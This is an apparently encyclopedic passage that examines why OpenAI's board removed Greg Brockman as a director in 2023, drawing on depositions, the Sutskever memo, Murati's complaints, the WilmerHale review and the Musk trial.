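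By late 2026 Brockman had far wider duties but apparently still no board seat. After a sabbatical that Fortune (2024) reported would last until the end of 2024, he led OpenAI's data-centre expansion, which Fortune (2025) called a "comeback of sorts". He took over the ChatGPT product business when its head, Fidji Simo, went on medical leave in April 2026, and kept it when she stepped down in July. CNBC then described him as OpenAI's new second-in-command, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that in August he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending. Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarises a Verge article from that month, which reported that he was running day-to-day operations while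 Altman remained chief executive. Altman had rejoined the board in March 2024 and was one of the nonprofit's eight directors in May 2026, according to Courthouse News. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). OpenAI is not known to have announced Brockman's return to the board.

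## The board's reasons for removing Brockman and the replies to them

OpenAI's directors gave a public reason for firing Altman but none for removing Brockman. On Friday 17 November they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Field quotes a statement from that Sunday in which they added that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but she quotes nothing from it about Brockman.

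The case against Altman has since become fairly clear. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes excerpts from a deposition in which McCauley confirmed six complaints. In her account, Altman had wrongly told the directors that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He had not told them about a GPT-4 test in India that skipped such a review, or about ChatGPT's release. He had also been slow to add an AI safety expert to the board, and had misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner. According to Adi Robertson's trial coverage in The Verge, Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any one action, led to the firing.

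None of the six complaints is about Brockman. Neither McCauley nor Toner gives a reason for his removal in the published excerpts, and D'Angelo does not seem to have given one anywhere. The directors may have objected to Brockman's conduct as an executive, since documents and testimony show that they had heard complaints about it. Or they may have expected him to use his seat to help Altman, though this is an inference.

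### The Brockman memo

At his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo critical of Brockman, similar to the one about Altman, and had sent it to the board. He said his lawyers had a copy. At the end of the session, Musk's lawyer, Molo, complained that his side had learned of this only that day. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's lawyers had long known about the memo and had never asked for it.

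Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson sided with Musk, found the memo relevant and ordered Sutskever to produce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). The article mistakenly calls Brockman the memo's author. Hixson reasoned that the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no basis to know that a copy survived. He later set a deadline of 5 November unless Sutskever obtained a stay, CTech reported.

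On 31 October District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order. MLex (2025) reported that she wrote that the board had "reviewed" the memo before firing Altman. Her wording goes a little further than Sutskever's testimony that he had sent it. The independent directors therefore very likely knew of his criticisms of Brockman when they acted, though they may not have agreed with them.

Nobody seems to have published Sutskever's memo about Brockman, even after the order and the trial. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reviewed Sutskever's memos for a New Yorker article about Altman in April 2026. Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on that article, that Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI, and regretted that readers could not see the material. The Altman memo ran to 52 pages, so the Brockman memo would be about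 18 pages if the two figures count the same documents.

Molo gave the most direct public description of Sutskever's criticism, saying at the trial that it concerned Brockman as a manager. According to Lopatto and Field, he raised it while discussing layoffs at the OpenAI Foundation, which he said Brockman had carried out. Molo was trying to discredit Brockman, and a lawyer's question is not evidence. He may also have meant the memo about Altman, which contains remarks about Brockman.

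### Murati's complaint

The most specific known complaint about Brockman came from Murati. She said that he reported to her but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. She raised this with the board as part of a longer list of complaints about Altman's management. Keach Hagey reported the complaint in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, and the blogger Zvi summarised the article in *OpenAI #12*.

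Brockman's position on the board would have made this harder for Murati to deal with. He reported to her in his daily work, but he also chaired the board that could fire her boss, Altman. She could hardly discipline Brockman without Altman's support, and by her account Altman was the person he went to.

In Zvi's summary, Murati blames Altman at least as much as Brockman, because Altman let the arrangement continue. Altman responded to her complaints by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever's memo on Altman describes similar meetings under the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". The memo is weak corroboration, since Murati was probably the source for both accounts.

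A document written before the crisis is better evidence that the problem was real. In September 2022, Murati wrote to Altman that she did not want to learn of his concerns "from others", because this undermined the company's leadership. She asked him to come directly to her when he was unsure how things were going. Field, who describes the document, does not report that it named Brockman. In her deposition, Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman and called them "completely management related".

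Murati's role as a source may also explain why the directors gave Brockman no reason on the call. Zvi reads Hagey's article as suggesting that they stayed quiet largely to protect her. If they had told Brockman he was losing his seat for going over her head, he would have known at once that she had complained, just as they were making her interim chief executive.

### How Sutskever checked his claims

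In the 2025 deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, attacked Sutskever's methods, and one of her examples was a claim about Brockman. Sutskever had written in the Altman memo that Brockman "was essentially fired from Stripe", the payments company where he worked before OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Murati had told him this, and he offered no other evidence. He said that he "fully believed" what she told him and that it "didn't occur" to him to check with Brockman.

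Sutskever also thought that a screenshot of texts between Brockman and Altman had come from Murati. His account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, came from her as well, and she had heard it from Lightcap. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so.

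When asked about relying on second-hand knowledge, Sutskever said it could be useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". He had also come to think the process was rushed. But he did not withdraw his criticisms, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. His memory is also open to challenge because, according to Zvi's *OpenAI*, Toner disputes his account of brief talks that weekend about merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic.

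All of this concerns the Altman memo. Sutskever wrote the Brockman memo for the same purpose, and Murati, as Brockman's manager, would have been an obvious source. He probably didn't check it much more carefully than the Altman memo, but without the text, nobody outside the case can tell how much of it depended on her.

Sutskever also took Brockman's side in one part of the Altman memo. Before leaving OpenAI in 2020, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of the company's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, and testified that Altman should have rejected them outright.

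### An ally of Altman on the board

Sutskever testified that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He was therefore counting which directors were loyal to Altman, and Brockman was obviously a friend. None of the four directors who removed Brockman seems to have given this as the reason, but he could have caused trouble if he had stayed.

Brockman could not have reversed Altman's firing by himself, because he would have had one vote against four on a five-member board. Even after Sutskever changed sides on Monday, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would have outvoted the two of them. But if the 2016 bylaws still applied, Brockman could have refused to sign written decisions, and the board would have had to decide matters such as Shear's appointment at a meeting with two days' notice. He would also have been entitled to attend that meeting, and could have told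 Altman what the directors were planning.

Toner's account of April 2023, which Heath reproduces, is the best testimony that a director distrusted Brockman on such matters. Altman emailed the board that month, saying that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and asking whether the others agreed that D'Angelo should step down. Toner was surprised because the directors had already discussed which conflicts were unacceptable and settled on close involvement with a company that trained its own advanced language models. Poe, the chatbot product of D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran on other companies' models.

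When Toner pointed this out, Brockman offered a different reason. He wrote that D'Angelo was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, and later learned that he had never tried to solve the supposed problem. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse", because D'Angelo had become more active in overseeing the company.

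Brockman's reason had some merit, since a customer who is also a director can put employees in an awkward position. But the change in reasons made Toner suspicious, and she was one of the four directors who removed him seven months later. Her testimony shows that she believed he had helped Altman try to weaken the board's oversight, but she does not say in the excerpt that this was why she voted to remove him.

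Brockman's attempts to remove other directors also cannot explain why he lost his seat while Sutskever kept his. Sutskever testified that he too had supported Toner's removal, "at least at one point", and that he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for her to publish her October 2023 paper while she was a director. The clearest difference between the two in November was that Sutskever wanted Altman removed.

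Farrow and Marantz reported that when Altman became chief executive, he promised to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. Brockman called the promise informal and said that Altman had volunteered it. Other directors were alarmed when they found out, according to the passage that Zvi quotes. There is no sign that Sutskever asked Brockman to help him invoke the promise. This suggests that he did not expect Brockman to agree, though he may instead have thought that Altman would not keep his word.

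### Why the board wanted Brockman to stay as president

If the directors believed Brockman was unfit to help run OpenAI, it made little sense to announce that he would stay on as president. They may have valued him as an engineer and hoped to limit his authority as a manager, but they announced no change to his duties.

Murati's narrower complaint fits the arrangement much better. With Altman gone and Murati as chief executive, Brockman could have gone over her head only to the board, where he was losing his seat. If he had kept it, Murati would have been managing someone with a vote on whether she kept her job. However, she would have had the same difficulty with Sutskever, who remained both chief scientist and a director, which weakens this explanation.

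The directors feared Brockman's loyalty to Altman, which explains why they removed him and treated Sutskever differently. They could take away Brockman's vote and his access to their discussions while OpenAI kept his technical skill. They would have had to assume that he would accept this and keep working for the people who had fired Altman. That was a bad misjudgement, but Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

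The directors may have had both reasons in mind. Brockman's loyalty to Altman explains more of what they did, but more direct evidence supports the complaints about his conduct. In either case, the directors should have given Brockman a reason. He called their actions both "wrongly conceived" and "wrongly executed", and he had no chance to answer the memo or Murati's complaint before he lost his seat. According to Lopatto and Field, Murati herself testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" in firing Altman.

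### The WilmerHale review

The new board assigned Taylor and Summers to oversee an independent inquiry, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. At Sutskever's deposition, Eddy described the inquiry's subject as the removal of both "Sam and Greg". OpenAI announced the results in March 2024 and said the firm had interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

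WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in firing him, but that his conduct had not made the firing necessary. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting him respond.

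OpenAI published no comparable finding about Brockman's board seat. Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the old board and both Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI expressed full confidence in the two men's leadership. These statements supported Brockman as an executive but did not address Murati's complaint or whether the directors had been wrong to remove him. The new board restored Altman's seat at the same time, but not Brockman's.

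OpenAI released only a summary of about 800 words, so it is hard to judge how thoroughly the firm examined either man. People involved said that WilmerHale never wrote a report and briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Taylor called the review "thorough and independent" and said there had been "no need for a formal written report". Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", according to the New Yorker article quoted by Zvi. Zvi took from the article that the firm had looked for possible crimes and neglected the broader questions about Altman's honesty. An inquiry like that would not have covered ordinary misconduct such as going around a manager.

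McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. Heath reports that she testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and that Taylor himself may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the episode was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She was a witness for Musk, the father of her children, but the fact that no report appeared does not depend on her testimony. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he was too removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

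### What the Musk trial could settle

Musk's lawsuit made much of this evidence public, though the case was not about the board's decision. He sued Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, unwind the for-profit company, and remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles.

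The court could decide both claims without deciding whether four directors had good reason to remove Brockman from the board in 2023. The case against Brockman was largely about money and the nonprofit's original purpose. In one excerpt that Heath published, a lawyer asked him about a diary entry in which he wondered what would "take me to 1 billion". Brockman said that the mission was his primary motivation, but agreed that reaching $1 billion had been another. A jury could find this damning, but it does not show how he treated Murati. The jury could also reject Musk's claims while believing all of the Brockman memo.

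Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner mainly to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Molo used Sutskever's criticism of Brockman in much the same way. If Musk had won the order he wanted against Brockman, Brockman would have lost his executive role, the one position the board had let him keep in November 2023. Brockman was still OpenAI's president months after the trial.
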